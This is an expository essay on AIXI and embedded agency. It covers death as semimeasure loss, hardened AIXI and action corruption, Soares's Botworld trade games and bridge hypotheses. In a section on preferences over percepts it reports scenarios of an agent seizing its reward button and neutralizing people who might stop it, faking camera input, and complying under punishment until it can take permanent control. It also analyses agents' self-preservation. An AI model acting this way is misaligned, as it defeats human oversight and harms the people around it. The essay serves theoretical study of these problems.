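Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proposed interpreting the semimeasure loss as AIXI's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. By death they mean that the agent receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. An agent that receives no more percepts also stops acting, because its policy chooses an action only after each new percept.

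Martin and colleagues compare death as semimeasure loss with a more familiar model, in which death is a trap where the agent receives the same death percept for ever, whatever it does. For any environment with some semimeasure loss, one can build a second environment that delivers a zero-reward death percept with exactly the missing probability and then repeats it for ever. Every policy has the same value in both environments, because the second adds only terms multiplied by zero. An agent that maximizes expected reward will therefore behave the same way in both. They conclude that an agent can reason effectively about death without explicitly representing it.

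This second environment is very close to Xia's patch, with its special symbol that nothing else can follow. Even without the patch, AIXI behaves as if it had such a symbol. The first of the three AIXI specialists saw no real difference between receiving no more observations and receiving a fixed observation such as "black" for ever, with a fixed reward that might be neutral or the worst possible. The theorem confirms this when the fixed reward is zero, but with any other reward the two cases can lead to different choices.

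(The formula for AIXI given at the start counts only programs that print every percept up to the last cycle. A program that falls silent earlier contributes nothing to it, not even the rewards from before the silence. Martin and colleagues use a later version that does count those rewards, and they cite a proof by Leike and Hutter that the two versions are not equivalent.)

Because the value of death is always zero, an agent's attitude to death depends on the scale of its other rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) illustrates this with an environment in which an agent has two buttons. The safe button gives a reward of 1 in every cycle. The risky button gives a reward of 2, but each press has a one-in-two chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The first reward counts for a half, the second for a quarter, the third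 for an eighth, and so on.

Always pressing the safe button is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which equals 1. With the risky button, the first reward arrives with probability 1/2 and is weighted by 1/2, so it contributes 2 · 1/4. The second arrives with probability 1/4 and is weighted by 1/4, contributing 2 · 1/16. The series adds up to 2/3, so the agent chooses the safe button. If the designer subtracts 3 from every reward, the safe button's reward becomes −2 and the risky button's becomes −1.

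| Rewards (safe, risky) | Value of the safe button | Value of the risky button | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 | Safe |
| −2 and −1 | −2 | −1/3 | Risky |

If the risky button carried no danger, it would be worth exactly 1 more than the safe one on both scales, and subtracting 3 would not affect the choice. But the risky button can kill the agent, and the subtraction lowers the value of living while leaving the value of dying at zero. Martin and colleagues prove the general result for an agent that already knows its environment. If no reward is negative and some available action has a value above zero, the agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it immediately. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can.

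They suggest that a designer could use this as a safety device, because an agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, before it could improve itself into something dangerous. They add that a suicidal agent would also be a safety risk. In Xia's training scheme, a trainer who punishes AIXI with negative rewards may give it a reason to drop the anvil, if it expects more punishment than reward from staying alive. The trainer can avoid this by keeping rewards positive and lowering them as punishment.

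With rewards on the usual scale from 0 to 1, then, AIXI avoids death to the extent that it predicts death. The remaining question in Bensinger's argument is how much weight AIXI gives its silent programs when it considers the anvil. Other models make an agent mortal by giving it program code that the environment can edit.

### Why survival teaches the wrong lesson

AIXI's own experience can only lower that weight. Suppose AIXI initially gives equal weight to two environments, one that kills the agent with a probability of 10% in every cycle and a safe one that produces the same percepts with the same relative frequencies but never kills. In the risky environment, AIXI has only a 90% chance of receiving a percept in a given cycle, so each cycle it survives multiplies the odds that it is in that environment by 0.9. After ten cycles the odds are about 1 to 3, and after fifty they are about 1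 to 200. Only about one agent in 200 would survive fifty cycles in the risky environment, and it would be almost certain that it had never been in danger.

Martin and colleagues prove that the odds of the risky environment against its safe twin can never rise, because only the agent's own death could raise them and the agent cannot learn from that. They also show that, if the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimate of the chance of dying in the next cycle tends to zero over an endless history, however high the real risk is. Wyeth also mentions this in his correction, but adds that an ending can still be the most plausible hypothesis in particular cases.

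One of those cases is a danger that AIXI has always avoided. In a second example, Martin and colleagues describe an agent that can either stay where it is, which is safe, or jump off a cliff, which is certain to kill it. As long as the agent stays put, the deadly environment and its safe twin predict the same percepts, so their relative odds never change and the agent goes on believing that a jump might kill it. AIXI becomes sure that it is immortal only by taking risks and surviving them. It can be almost certain that it will live for ever and still expect that acting differently would kill it.

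This helps AIXI's defenders, but it only preserves caution that AIXI already has. Whether AIXI avoids the cliff to begin with depends on how much weight it gives the deadly environment before any jump, and so on the dispute over program length. Bensinger is right that AIXI can never learn about its own death from direct evidence, but neither can anyone else. People learn that cliffs are deadly from other people's falls and from general knowledge about bodies. AIXI could do the same if the programs that best fit such evidence made no exception for its own hardware.

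### Reading the loss as ignorance

The calculations about death assume that a silent program predicts death. Wyeth and Hutter write that they know of no strong argument that the semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a chance of dying. Silent programs are in AIXI's hypothesis class because no algorithm can remove them, and a program may stop producing output because its calculation never finishes, regardless of what is happening to the machine that runs AIXI. Hutter is an author of both papers, so he is reconsidering an assumption in his own earlier work.

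The alternative they propose is to treat the missing probability as ignorance. In the example with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, the missing 0.1 could belong to either reward. The probability of a reward of 1 then lies somewhere between 0.8 and 0.9, and that of a reward of 0 between 0.1 and 0.2. AIXI's forecast becomes a whole set of probability distributions, known as a credal set. To choose an action, the agent calculates the expected reward under the least favourable distribution in the set and picks the action for which this figure is highest. (The calculation uses a tool called the Choquet integral.)

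If rewards are never negative and can be zero, this gives every policy the same value as the death reading does, because the worst that can follow a silence is zero reward forever. On other scales the two readings can differ. In the two-button example, the lowest possible reward is 1, so an ignorant but pessimistic agent counts every missing future as 1 per cycle. This raises the value of the risky button by 2/3 to 4/3, against 1 for the safe button. On the lowered scale, the risky button has a value of −5/3 and the safe button −2. The agent presses the risky button on both scales, by the same margin of 1/3, so shifting the rewards no longer changes its choice.

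The ignorance reading thus removes the odd switch between self-preservation and suicide, but it does so by assuming that every history goes on for ever, which is the assumption the critics complained about. With rewards between 0 and 1, AIXI behaves the same under either reading and avoids whatever it expects to stop its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory. They point out that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism, and that a principled way of redistributing the missing probability might be better.

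### Why people don't drop anvils on themselves

Rob's evidence that some agent could do better than AIXI is that humans don't drop anvils on their own heads. He thinks this is because people see themselves as physical things. Cyan replied that his children would have been maimed or killed long ago by that kind of mistake if their parents had not taken precautions and watched them. The first specialist similarly argued that any learner may not know an anvil is harmful before dropping one, whether or not it knows its own algorithm. The specialist thought that designers could teach AIXI as adults teach children, with very bad rewards and some deception, and that this might be easier than parenting because AIXI explores no more than is rational.

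Another commenter, Peterdjones, argued that pain, a built-in punishment for bodily harm, keeps most people from doing anything suicidally stupid. Bensinger replied that it doesn't prevent texting while driving or heavy drinking. He said that when people cannot reason about death, they depend on what evolution happened to equip them for, and that an AI in the same position would need constant supervision. Both are partly right. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly even though they know they have bodies, so self-knowledge is not enough. But pain gives no warning of an odourless gas, which people avoid because they understand what it would do to them.

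Many people expect their experience to continue after death, much as Bensinger says AIXI does. V_V observed that religious people still wear helmets where heavy objects might fall, and go to hospital when they are ill. A religious ban on suicide can't explain this, since it wouldn't require them to spend so much money and effort on staying alive. An agent can apparently be wrong about death and still behave sensibly if its other motives are strong enough. But humans got those motives from evolution, and AIXI would need a substitute.

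In his reply to Peterdjones, Bensinger distinguished two sources of error. An agent can make mistakes because it has seen too little, as every learner does at first, or because its prior (the probabilities it starts with) is biased. He objected to AIXI on the second ground, arguing that its prior is biased against the truth about its own hardware, so it would go wrong even with unlimited computing power and plenty of representative data.

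He also told Cyan that his criticism is "very wrong" if AIXI starts without a conception of death but eventually arrives at one. He saw the key question as whether AIXI ever becomes a consistently rational agent. The work on semimeasure loss meets part of this condition. AIXI's hypotheses include endings from the start, and if rewards are never negative, it counts an ending as the loss of all future reward. But no theorem shows that a physical AIXI with ordinary experience would come to expect an anvil in particular to cause an ending, and the results on survival show that its own close escapes would make it expect this less.

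Cyan thought an AI needed to understand only that it would no longer learn or act if it died. He understood his own death in the same way, though he could not imagine what it is like not to exist. Bensinger wanted an agent that could also think about the world after its own death, because people build an AI to improve the world, not to look after its internal states. V_V gave the example of an AI that crashes its spaceship into an asteroid to steer the asteroid away from Earth. AIXI would refuse to do this if it knew the crash would end its percepts and it had any prospect of positive reward from staying alive. It could predict that Earth would survive, but it would receive no reward after the crash.

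## Whether AIXI can cope with changes to the machine that runs it

An anvil dropped on a machine destroys it, but most changes leave it running. Radiation can flip a bit in a robot's memory, so that the robot turns right when its program selected left. Engineers can deliberately cause the same error for a while with an electrode or a magnet, or they can improve the robot by fitting a faster processor. A damaged robot has to notice that its actions don't match its commands and avoid whatever caused this. Deliberate tampering can let it learn this safely, because the engineers can stop before they do lasting harm. To want an improvement, the agent has to expect that a changed version of itself would choose better than it does now.

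AIXI plans as if nothing could alter its policy, so Bensinger concluded that it would never take seriously the idea that an injury or upgrade could change its thinking. AIXI's defenders answered that most such changes are just more facts about the environment.

### When the wrong arm moves

The first of the three AIXI specialists gave the simplest version of this answer. Suppose that from cycle 718 onwards, the command to stretch out the left arm stretches out the right arm. AIXI's hypothesis class contains a program that behaves this way, because a program can respond differently to the same action before and after a given cycle. That program was the true environment all along, and AIXI only has to find this out. Specifying the cycle takes about 10 bits and the swap perhaps 3 more, so at first the program has about one eight-thousandth of the weight of a program in which the arms never swap.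 But the first time AIXI commands the left arm and sees the right one move, the simpler program has made a wrong prediction, and AIXI rules it out.

The specialist said the same about changes to the sensors. The only condition is that the change must be computable, and no computable agent could understand an incomputable change either. The specialist wasn't worried about upgrades to the chip, because a chip that can compute the incomputable doesn't need them. AIXI could still discover that it can improve the rest of the robot.

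This reply works well for a fault in the wiring between the chip and the arm. The chip sent "left", AIXI remembers "left", and the camera shows that something else happened. A fault inside the chip is harder to handle. If radiation makes the calculation itself come out as "right", the chip sends "right" and the robot's memory may record "right" as its own choice, which would leave AIXI with no mismatch to learn from.

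Cyan, who had defended AIXI in earlier discussions, ran into this gap in the comments on *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*. He tried to describe a program that simulates the robot's whole body, including an approximation of its chip. In each cycle, the program takes AIXI's action and sets the voltage on the simulated chip's output wire to match. It then works out how the room responds and what voltage arrives on the chip's input wire, and stops there. It never follows the signal through the chip, from the input wire back to the output wire. A laser could cut the simulated chip in half, and AIXI's next action would still appear on the output wire. Cyan announced that he had found the Cartesian boundary, and conceded the point to Soares. (AIXI's class also contains programs that stop listening to AIXI after such a cut, like the one in V_V's handover example, but AIXI would need a reason to favour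 them.)

Soares concluded from this that AIXItl might notice that its memory contents match the steps of its reasoning, but would not expect a change in the memory to change the reasoning. It therefore "wouldn't pay a penny" to protect its code from a cosmic ray. He allowed that it might learn to avoid cosmic rays if every hit happened to lower its reward, but he thought this would be a lucky coincidence that would not hold in every situation.

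### What Hutter and Wyeth disagreed about

According to Wyeth, Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its own head. Hutter argues that people historically believed in an immaterial soul and mostly got along fine, so dualism can't be much of a handicap in the real world. Wyeth was not persuaded at first. When an electrode in someone's brain changes what they do, other people can infer that thinking is physical. Wyeth wondered whether AIXI could make the same discovery. He and Hutter disagreed about this for some time before realizing they were using different definitions of AIXI.

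The two definitions agree as long as the machine carries out AIXI's choices, but they differ after an action that AIXI would not have chosen. If AIXI is defined only as the policy with the highest expected reward, its behavior in this case is undefined, because that policy never produces such a history. The obvious way to extend the definition is to keep the unchosen action in the history and pick the best action from there on. Wyeth compares this to a video game that a dumb friend has been playing badly while AIXI watched both the screen and the buttons. When the friend hands over the controller, AIXI plays as well as it can. It attributes the earlier bad moves to the friend and doesn't take them as evidence about the rules of the game. If electrodes had made AIXI's own chip choose badly, it would treat those choices the same way.

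Under the other definition, AIXI ignores its record of past actions and works out what it would have done. It remembers its percepts $e_1, e_2, \ldots$ and calculates

$$a^*_t=\pi_{\text{AIXI}}(a^*_1e_1\ldots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1}),$$

where $\pi_{\text{AIXI}}$ is AIXI's ordinary policy, with some fixed rule for breaking ties. The calculation starts with $a^*_1$, the action AIXI chooses before it has seen anything. Adding the first percept gives $a^*_2$, and so on up to the present. If the robot saw its arm go right in a cycle for which this calculation gives "left", AIXI's hypotheses about the environment now have to explain the difference. Wyeth, who devised this version with Hutter, now calls it "hardened AIXI", after the hardening of electronics against radiation. It is no less computable than ordinary AIXI if nearly optimal actions are good enough, although an approximation takes about $t$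 times as long to settle on its action in cycle $t$.

Wyeth suggests that people may work in a similar way. They remember hearing their own words and seeing their hands move, but these are memories of percepts. They may have no separate record of what they decided to say or do, and may reconstruct those decisions afterwards. He admits that this argument is far from rigorous.

### A harmless test with swapped commands

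Suppose a robot can send the command "left" or "right" in each cycle, and its camera shows which way its arm moves. Moving the arm left pays 1 and moving it right pays 0. Engineers have put a harmless magnet next to the chip, and a lamp lights up while the magnet is on. During that time, the chip sends the opposite of the command that AIXI's formula picks. In the first two cycles the magnet is off, and the robot chooses left and earns 1 each time. The lamp then comes on for cycles 3 and 4. Three programs fit everything so far:

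- The plain program (10 bits) makes the arm obey every command.
- The swap program (13 bits) reverses the commands while the lamp is on.
- The stuck program (14 bits) moves the arm right while the lamp is on, whatever the command.

Their weights are in the ratio 16 to 2 to 1. AIXI therefore expects "left" to work in cycle 3 and chooses it under either definition. The magnet turns the command into "right", so the arm moves right and the reward is 0. From then on, AIXI behaves differently under the two definitions.

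| | Ordinary AIXI, which keeps the action sent | Hardened AIXI, which recalculates its action |
|---|---|---|
| Action assumed for cycle 3 | Right | Left |
| Programs that still fit | Plain and stuck (16 to 1) | Swap and stuck (2 to 1) |
| Choice in cycle 4 | Left | Right |
| What happens in cycle 4 | Arm moves right, reward 0 | Arm moves left, reward 1 |

Ordinary AIXI has ruled out the swap program, which is the true one, because that program predicted that a "right" command would move the arm left. As long as the lamp stays on, ordinary AIXI will keep choosing left and getting no reward. Hardened AIXI has ruled out the plain program, and after cycle 4 it can rule out the stuck program too. It has now learned how to get its reward with the magnet on.

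A robot can't fully correct for every fault. Samuel Alexander, who also works on AIXI, suggested a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where some rooms have enough radiation to flip bits and make the robot misbehave. According to Wyeth, ordinary AIXI would keep going back into such a room, each time planning to behave properly. Hardened AIXI would learn that its commands go wrong there, and it could stay out if the errors outweighed the value of the work inside. This also answers Soares's cosmic ray example. Hardened AIXI would pay for shielding once it had learned that radiation makes its commands fail, although it would still not believe that its reasoning takes place in the chip.

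### The equivalence theorem

Wyeth also proved a general result about action corruption. Let $\mu$ be the environment, and let $f$ be a rule that gives the probability of each action being carried out, given the action AIXI chose and everything that has happened so far. The corruption can count as part of the agent, in which case hardened AIXI's policy $\pi_{\text{off}}$ becomes the corrupted policy $f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}$. It can also count as part of the world. This gives a new environment, $\mu_f$, which takes in the chosen action, corrupts it, and then responds as $\mu$ would. The theorem is that any series of percepts has the same probability in both cases:

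$$\sum_{a'_1\ldots a'_t}\mu^{\,f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}}(a'_1e_1\ldots a'_te_t)\;=\;\mu_f^{\,\pi_{\text{AIXI}}}(a^*_1e_1\ldots a^*_te_t).$$

The left side sums the probabilities of all the action sequences $a'$ that the corrupted machine might carry out while receiving these percepts. The right side is the probability that ordinary AIXI receives the same percepts in the environment $\mu_f$, where its choices reach the environment intact.

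One can check the equation cycle by cycle. Before the first percept, both agents choose $a^*_1$. The same rule $f$ corrupts this action and the same $\mu$ responds, so each possible first percept has the same probability for both agents. Given the same first percept, both agents choose $a^*_2$, because hardened AIXI ignores the action its machine actually carried out. The same reasoning applies to every later cycle. Since rewards are part of the percepts, both agents have the same expected reward.

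The theorem supplies the step missing from the first specialist's reply. An agent that recalculates its choices can treat even a fault inside its own chip as a feature of the environment. If the corruption is computable, the new environment belongs to AIXI's hypothesis class whenever the old one does, and AIXI's learning guarantees apply to it. In this sense, Wyeth says, hardened AIXI handles computable action corruption optimally. It also shares AIXI's weaknesses, so it can still ruin itself through a mistake it had no evidence to foresee.

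The theorem alone doesn't show that the robot would avoid the anvil, so Wyeth adds an informal argument. Before giving a robot powerful limbs, engineers would show it a great deal of data about the world and tamper with its chip in many harmless ways. It would see that magnets, heat and electric currents disturb its commands just as physics predicts. A program that already contains the laws of physics needs few extra bits to describe these effects, so the robot would give such programs more weight. They would also predict that a crushed chip might corrupt every later command, perhaps leaving the robot with no reward forever. Wyeth therefore expects hardened AIXI to avoid the anvil, and the wiki entry *Anvil Problem* notes that such a redefinition may fix the problem in practice. But the argument depends on the lengths of the competing programs, which nobody has calculated.

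Wyeth thinks hardened AIXI is unlikely to make the opposite mistake and conclude that its choices never have any effect, even though physics governs its chip whether or not anyone interferes. A program that derived AIXI's choices from the physics of the chip would often get them wrong, since no program in the class can reproduce AIXI exactly, whereas a program that takes the choices as input is right whenever the machine works properly. The agent would therefore believe that it was in control when it was, and would stop believing this in situations where its commands had failed before.

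### What the theorem leaves open

The requirement that the corruption be computable excludes some ordinary faults. Suppose radiation wipes the last ten percepts from the robot's memory, and the chip then correctly calculates AIXI's choice for the shortened history. The resulting action is wrong, but no program can compute it in general, because AIXI's policy is incomputable. The equation still holds, but the environment that includes this fault may lie outside AIXI's hypothesis class, in which case its learning guarantees don't apply.

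Hardened AIXI also learns about its own chip only when something interferes with the chip. By contrast, a person who has never had a head injury can still work out from books and other people's injuries that thinking depends on the brain. Wyeth suspects, but isn't certain, that hardened AIXI could not come to see itself as part of the universe just by observing that computers exist. He can't think of a case in which this would cause trouble in practice.

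Improvement is the least settled of these questions, because AIXI already chooses perfectly by its own standard and would gain nothing from a faster chip. Any real machine would run an approximation, though, and Genewein and colleagues expect approximations to get better with more computing power if they use the right algorithms. Suppose such a machine, running a version of hardened AIXI, gets a faster processor in cycle 1,000. When it recalculates its choice for cycle 400, it may find a better action than the one it took, and it would interpret the difference as corruption. If it found many such differences from the period when it was slow, it might conclude that more computing power prevents corruption and try to get more. Wyeth raised this possibility but could not prove it, because the approximations might not converge smoothly enough.

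One commenter told Wyeth that an agent can foresee a loss of intelligence more easily than a gain, because it may be able to predict what a slower version of itself would do but can't work out in advance what a version ten times smarter would think of. Wyeth agreed that this might be so. Recursive self-improvement, in which each improved version designs the next, is harder still. Wyeth and Hutter recommend an extension called reflective AIXI for other problems of embeddedness, but they don't know how even that agent would handle recursive self-improvement, since it also has unlimited computing power.

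By July 2025, Wyeth had stopped believing that the theory of AIXI could deal directly with agents whose computing power is limited. AIXI has no use for a calculator or a scratchpad, so the theory gives no guidance on when a weaker agent should use one. He had tried to design a version of AIXI that would send a few bits of advice to a weaker reasoner, but found that AIXI was too powerful for this to be interesting. He still thinks research on approximations may help.

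### A trade that requires new code

In all these cases, something happens to the machine and the agent has to respond. In *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*, Soares instead described a situation in which an agent has to change its own code to achieve its goal. He set it in *Botworld*, a simulated world that MIRI built to study agents that are part of their environment and can modify themselves. Its robots move around a grid of squares and handle objects. *Illiterate Botworld* (Soares 2014) represents a robot as a frame, an inventory, a processor and a set of memory registers. The registers store the program that controls the robot, so the program is as much a part of the world as the robot's cargo, and other robots can read it. *Exploring Botworld* divides each step of the simulation into an environment phase and a computation phase.

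The game has two squares and lasts five steps. The player's robot starts in the left square, its home, with cargo worth \$1. A second robot, Omega, waits in the right square with cargo worth \$100 and shields that the player's robot cannot break through in time. The score is the total value of what robots in the left square hold at the end. Omega is willing to trade its cargo for the cheaper one, but only with proof that the player's robot will keep its side of the bargain. Omega cannot simulate a program as large as AIXItl, so it reads only the first eight registers of the player's robot. These must contain a short, fixed program that will drop the cargo on the next step and do nothing else in that step.

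To win, the robot moves right, puts the required program into its registers, drops its own cargo while Omega does the same, picks up the \$100 cargo and goes home. Soares wrote a very small program that does this every time. He let the game repeat indefinitely for AIXItl, with the registers carrying over between rounds, so that AIXItl could learn the rules. But AIXItl's outputs go only to the register that controls the robot's movements, and its own code occupies the registers that Omega reads. Omega therefore never sees the required program, and the robot can get \$1 by staying at home but can never get the \$100, no matter how large AIXItl is or how long it trains.

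In an earlier discussion, Soares had sketched a simpler game in which the second robot hands over its prize only if the visitor's code is the smallest program that never does anything. He predicted that AIXI would find this program and imitate it by doing nothing forever, even though its own code would be unchanged and would still fail the robot's check. A commenter replied that AIXI would do nothing only until it saw that this didn't work. AIXI would then discard every hypothesis that had predicted success and rely on the rest.

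The commenter was right about how AIXI learns. With enough experience, AIXI can correctly predict that nothing it sends will bring the prize. But it still loses, because none of its outputs can change its registers, however accurate its predictions become. In the comments on *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*, Cyan explained that he had objected only to the claim that Solomonoff induction could not learn such facts, and Soares replied that he was not claiming this.

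### Whether the wiring is to blame

Another commenter thought that Soares was blaming AIXItl for a fault in the robot's design. Any robot that runs AIXItl needs a component, which the commenter called a router, to turn AIXItl's outputs into actions. If the router cannot express "move right", no program can win, however intelligent. A designer could just as well build a router that writes to the robot's registers. Soares replied that the theorems about AIXItl might no longer hold once the machine had rewritten itself. The commenter AlexMennen expected that such a robot would soon overwrite itself with something useless. He added that the same would happen to any agent that began without detailed knowledge of its world, and that Soares's small program wins only because its designer knew the rules.

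A further comment proposed getting around this by running AIXItl on a virtual machine, where each of its outputs is a complete new program for the robot. Before running a new program, the robot saves a copy of AIXItl in registers that the program can't reach. The program must be certain to finish, and its last instruction restores the copy. AIXItl can then try programs until Omega accepts one. Soares's rules seem to allow this, because Omega reads only eight registers and lets the program in the last of them start any other program after the trade. The commenter admitted that AIXItl would not know about the copy and could not protect it, so a stricter Omega could refuse to deal with any robot that kept one.

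This weakens Soares's claim that no AIXItl can win, which holds only for the way he connected AIXItl to the robot. But the guarantee that AIXItl matches or beats its competitors still fails, because it assumes that a machine affects the world only through its outputs, and a physical computer also affects it in other ways. Soares also stated the guarantee too broadly, since it covers only programs with short enough proofs.

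Soares's second game uses one of these other effects, heat. The robot and Omega get 2 points each if they cooperate. The robot can instead exploit Omega, which gives it 3 points and Omega none, but working out how takes a long calculation that heats up its processor. Omega has a thermometer and defects if the robot gets hot, in which case both get 1 point. AIXItl searches through an enormous number of programs in every cycle and cannot stop, so it is always hot and gets 1 point, while an agent that could choose not to think would get 2 by cooperating.

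One commenter objected that people can't stop their brains from giving off heat either. Soares answered that an ideal agent should still be able to win. Wyeth later called the example "not very good". If an approximation of AIXI can control which calculations its hardware runs, it will learn that some of them produce heat and that heat is followed by defection. If it can't control them, the game is unfair to it, though it can still learn to predict that it will get hot. He proposed a version in which the heat makes the hardware take actions the agent did not intend. Ordinary AIXI would not learn to predict these errors, because it does not predict its own decisions. These errors are a form of action corruption, which hardened AIXI can handle.

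A defender could also say that AIXI is meant only as a standard for measuring other agents, not as something to build. Shane Legg and Hutter turned the average reward that AIXI maximizes into a measure of intelligence. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI has the highest possible score on this measure by definition. Soares replied that the measure also assumes that agent and environment are separate. It therefore doesn't apply directly to a robot whose code other robots can read, and he did not know how to extend it to such robots in general.

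In the comments on *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*, Soares described his claims as fairly weak and obvious. They were that AIXI did not capture what he wanted to study, and that building a general AI would take more than better and better approximations of AIXI. He did not mean to condemn AIXI, which Hutter had not designed for studying self-modification. He thought that some variant of AIXItl could probably learn to use access to its own code, but starting there seemed backwards to him when he could use a model designed for agents that rewrite themselves.

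## What the critics proposed instead: locating the agent in a modelled world

Soares wanted to start from agents that are part of their world, but nobody had a theory of how such an agent should learn. MIRI's researchers named the missing theory naturalized induction. It would specify how a reasoner should form and weigh hypotheses about a world that contains the reasoner's own computations. Bensinger introduced the problem in *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013), which he wrote up from ideas Yudkowsky had posted on Facebook.

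In *The Problem with AIXI*, Rob proposes changing how a hypothesis is linked to the agent's experience. AIXI expects to perceive whatever its programs print, and Rob calls this link a "bridge axiom" because no evidence can change it. He would replace it with bridge hypotheses, which connect experiences to physical states in a modelled world and which the agent can revise. His agent would look for the simplest lawful universe in which something like itself receives its sensory data, whereas AIXI looks for the simplest program that could produce that data.

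### Cai and its nine tiles

Bensinger's example is an imaginary reasoner called Cai. At each step Cai sees four patches of colour, each cyan (C), magenta (M) or yellow (Y), and must predict the next four. So far it has seen CYYM, CYYY, CYCM and CYYY.

Cai starts out believing that it is the black tile at the centre of a three-by-three grid. Every tile is white, black or gray and changes according to fixed laws that depend only on its neighbours. Cai guesses that the four patches show the tiles to its south, west, north and east, in that order. It still has to work out how shades correspond to colours and what the laws are. Bensinger gives two hypotheses that fit:

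- Hypothesis A has a simple bridge. Black looks cyan, white looks yellow and gray looks magenta. Its physics is complicated. Gray and white tiles that touch exchange shades, but a white tile between a white one and a gray one turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it touches a third white tile.
- Hypothesis B has simple physics. Gray and white tiles that touch exchange shades, and nothing else ever changes. Its bridge is complicated, because a gray tile to the north looks cyan and not magenta.

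| Step | Colours seen | Grid according to A | Grid according to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CYYM | East gray | East gray |
| 2 | CYYY | Northeast corner gray | Northeast corner gray |
| 3 | CYCM | North black, east gray | North and east gray |
| 4 | CYYY | Northeast corner gray | Both northern corners gray |
| 5 | Not yet seen | North black, east gray, so CYCM | West, north and east gray, so CMCM |

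The hypotheses differ about the grid from the third step on, but Cai can't tell which is right until the fifth, when A predicts yellow in the west and B predicts magenta. Before then, its expectations depend on how it weighs a complicated bridge against complicated physics. If Cai penalizes complicated bridges too lightly, Bensinger warns, it could believe that the universe is a single apricot whose atoms each have their own link to some complex experience. If it penalizes them too heavily, it will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped exactly like its experiences. Bensinger doesn't say how large the penalty should be.

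The example explains what a bridge is, but it doesn't yet show how Cai differs from AIXI. For either rule, a program can simulate nine tiles, translate their shades into colours and print the result. AIXI's hypothesis class contains both programs, and the fifth step would rule out at least one of them. A commenter called laofmoonster made a similar point about a magnifying glass that turns the image upside down. AIXI could learn what the glass does to its view, which is almost a bridge hypothesis, and remain as Cartesian as before. The commenter asked where a bridge hypothesis records that one end of the bridge is a "self".

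Bensinger's answer requires a second kind of bridge, which connects experiences to the hardware that produces them. A single black tile can't do Cai's reasoning, so either the reasoning happens outside the grid or the world is far more complex than Cai thinks. To predict its own behaviour reliably, Cai would have to find out which physical processes carry out its computations. An AI that had examined its own transistors under a microscope might only need to learn whether a positive voltage corresponds to a 1 or a 0 in its experience. People had to make the same kind of discovery about the brain, which Aristotle thought cooled the blood. Designers could build the answer in, but they don't know the final laws of physics, and a fixed answer could become wrong when someone changes the hardware.

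MIRI's side had doubts about bridge hypotheses too. *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* (2014), a follow-up to the post about Cai, calls them "extremely awkward". An agent that permanently separates them from physical hypotheses may penalize complexity in one kind too heavily compared with the other. A scheme that works for one brain may also fail to predict what experience will be like after the visual cortex expands onto new hardware. One commenter thought nobody should try to get rid of bridges, because any agent that models a physical layer needs some way to get from that layer to its perceptions.

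### Preferences about percepts and preferences about the world

The critics had a related complaint about AIXI's goals. Its reward is part of its percept, so it acts to maximize the reward that comes through that channel, and the rest of the world matters only as a means to that. Rob says that once AIXI has learned enough about the people who press its reward button, it will find that its best policy is to seize the button and neutralize anyone who might stop it.

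Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, gives the example of an agent that earns reward when its camera shows smiling human faces. A capable agent could put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera and keep it there. If people punished it for such attempts, it might behave as they wanted until it could take permanent control of the reward. Sensors that are harder to fool don't solve the problem, because the agent pursues the intended goal only if that is the easiest way to get the reward. Soares mentions an automated search that was supposed to design an oscillating circuit but instead produced a radio, which used the tracks on the circuit board to pick up and amplify signals from nearby computers.

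In a comment on *The Problem with AIXI*, jimrandomh agreed that an agent with goals defined over a sensory channel has "already lost", but saw no reason why an agent based on Solomonoff induction must be built that way. Its utility function (the rule that scores outcomes) could take a model of the world as its input. The agent could then find itself in the model, at which point, jimrandomh wrote, the problem of self-modelling "vanishes immediately". Another commenter pointed out that Alex Mennen had already described a version of AIXI with a utility function of this kind.

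This change would solve much of the problem. An agent that wants Earth to survive could make the sacrifice in V_V's asteroid example. It would also have a reason to protect its body, since a crushed robot can't do anything more for Earth. But jimrandomh overstated the case, because changing the agent's goals doesn't add any hypotheses, and AIXI's hypothesis class still wouldn't include AIXI itself. The agent would protect its body only as far as it correctly predicted what damage would do.

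Other commenters doubted that anyone could write such a utility function. Matheist asked how to tie it to the world when the agent has only its perceptions, and Houshalter asked how it could give a sensible value to every possible state of an arbitrary program. Soares illustrates the difficulty with the goal of making as much diamond as possible, which sounds easy to define. Diamond is carbon in which each atom is bonded to four other carbon atoms, so one could count such atoms and add up the count over time. But the agent's best model of the world may be a program that doesn't explicitly represent atoms. If the model is written in terms of quantum fields, something in it should roughly correspond to atoms, but the correspondence may be convoluted and full of borderline cases. Soares calls the task of finding this correspondence ontology identification, and he treats it as an unsolved part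 of stating what an embedded agent is supposed to do.

### Three questions without answers

Soares's paper was an attempt to state naturalized induction as precisely as Solomonoff had stated his own problem. Solomonoff's version specifies which environments a predictor might face, how to score it in each one and how much each one counts. If $S_M(A)$ is the score of predictor $A$ in environment $M$, and $\langle M\rangle$ is the length of $M$ in bits, the predictor's total score is

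$$\mathrm{SI}(A)=\sum_{M}2^{-\langle M\rangle}\,S_M(A).$$

Soares asked what should replace each of these three parts when the predictor belongs to the environment.

The sum can't run over all programs, because most of them don't contain the predictor. It might run over those that do, but nobody had defined what it means for one program to contain another. The set must also include the real world, whatever that turns out to be. Today's physics seems computable to any desired precision, but physics once looked Newtonian, and an AI meant to surpass its designers' science shouldn't depend on that science being right.

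The score raises a different problem, because Solomonoff's predictor can only watch, whereas an embedded one can build better sensors or make its surroundings duller and so easier to predict. Soares doesn't know whether either should improve its score. Simple worlds should get more weight, but the simplicity of "possible realities" is harder to define than the length of a program.

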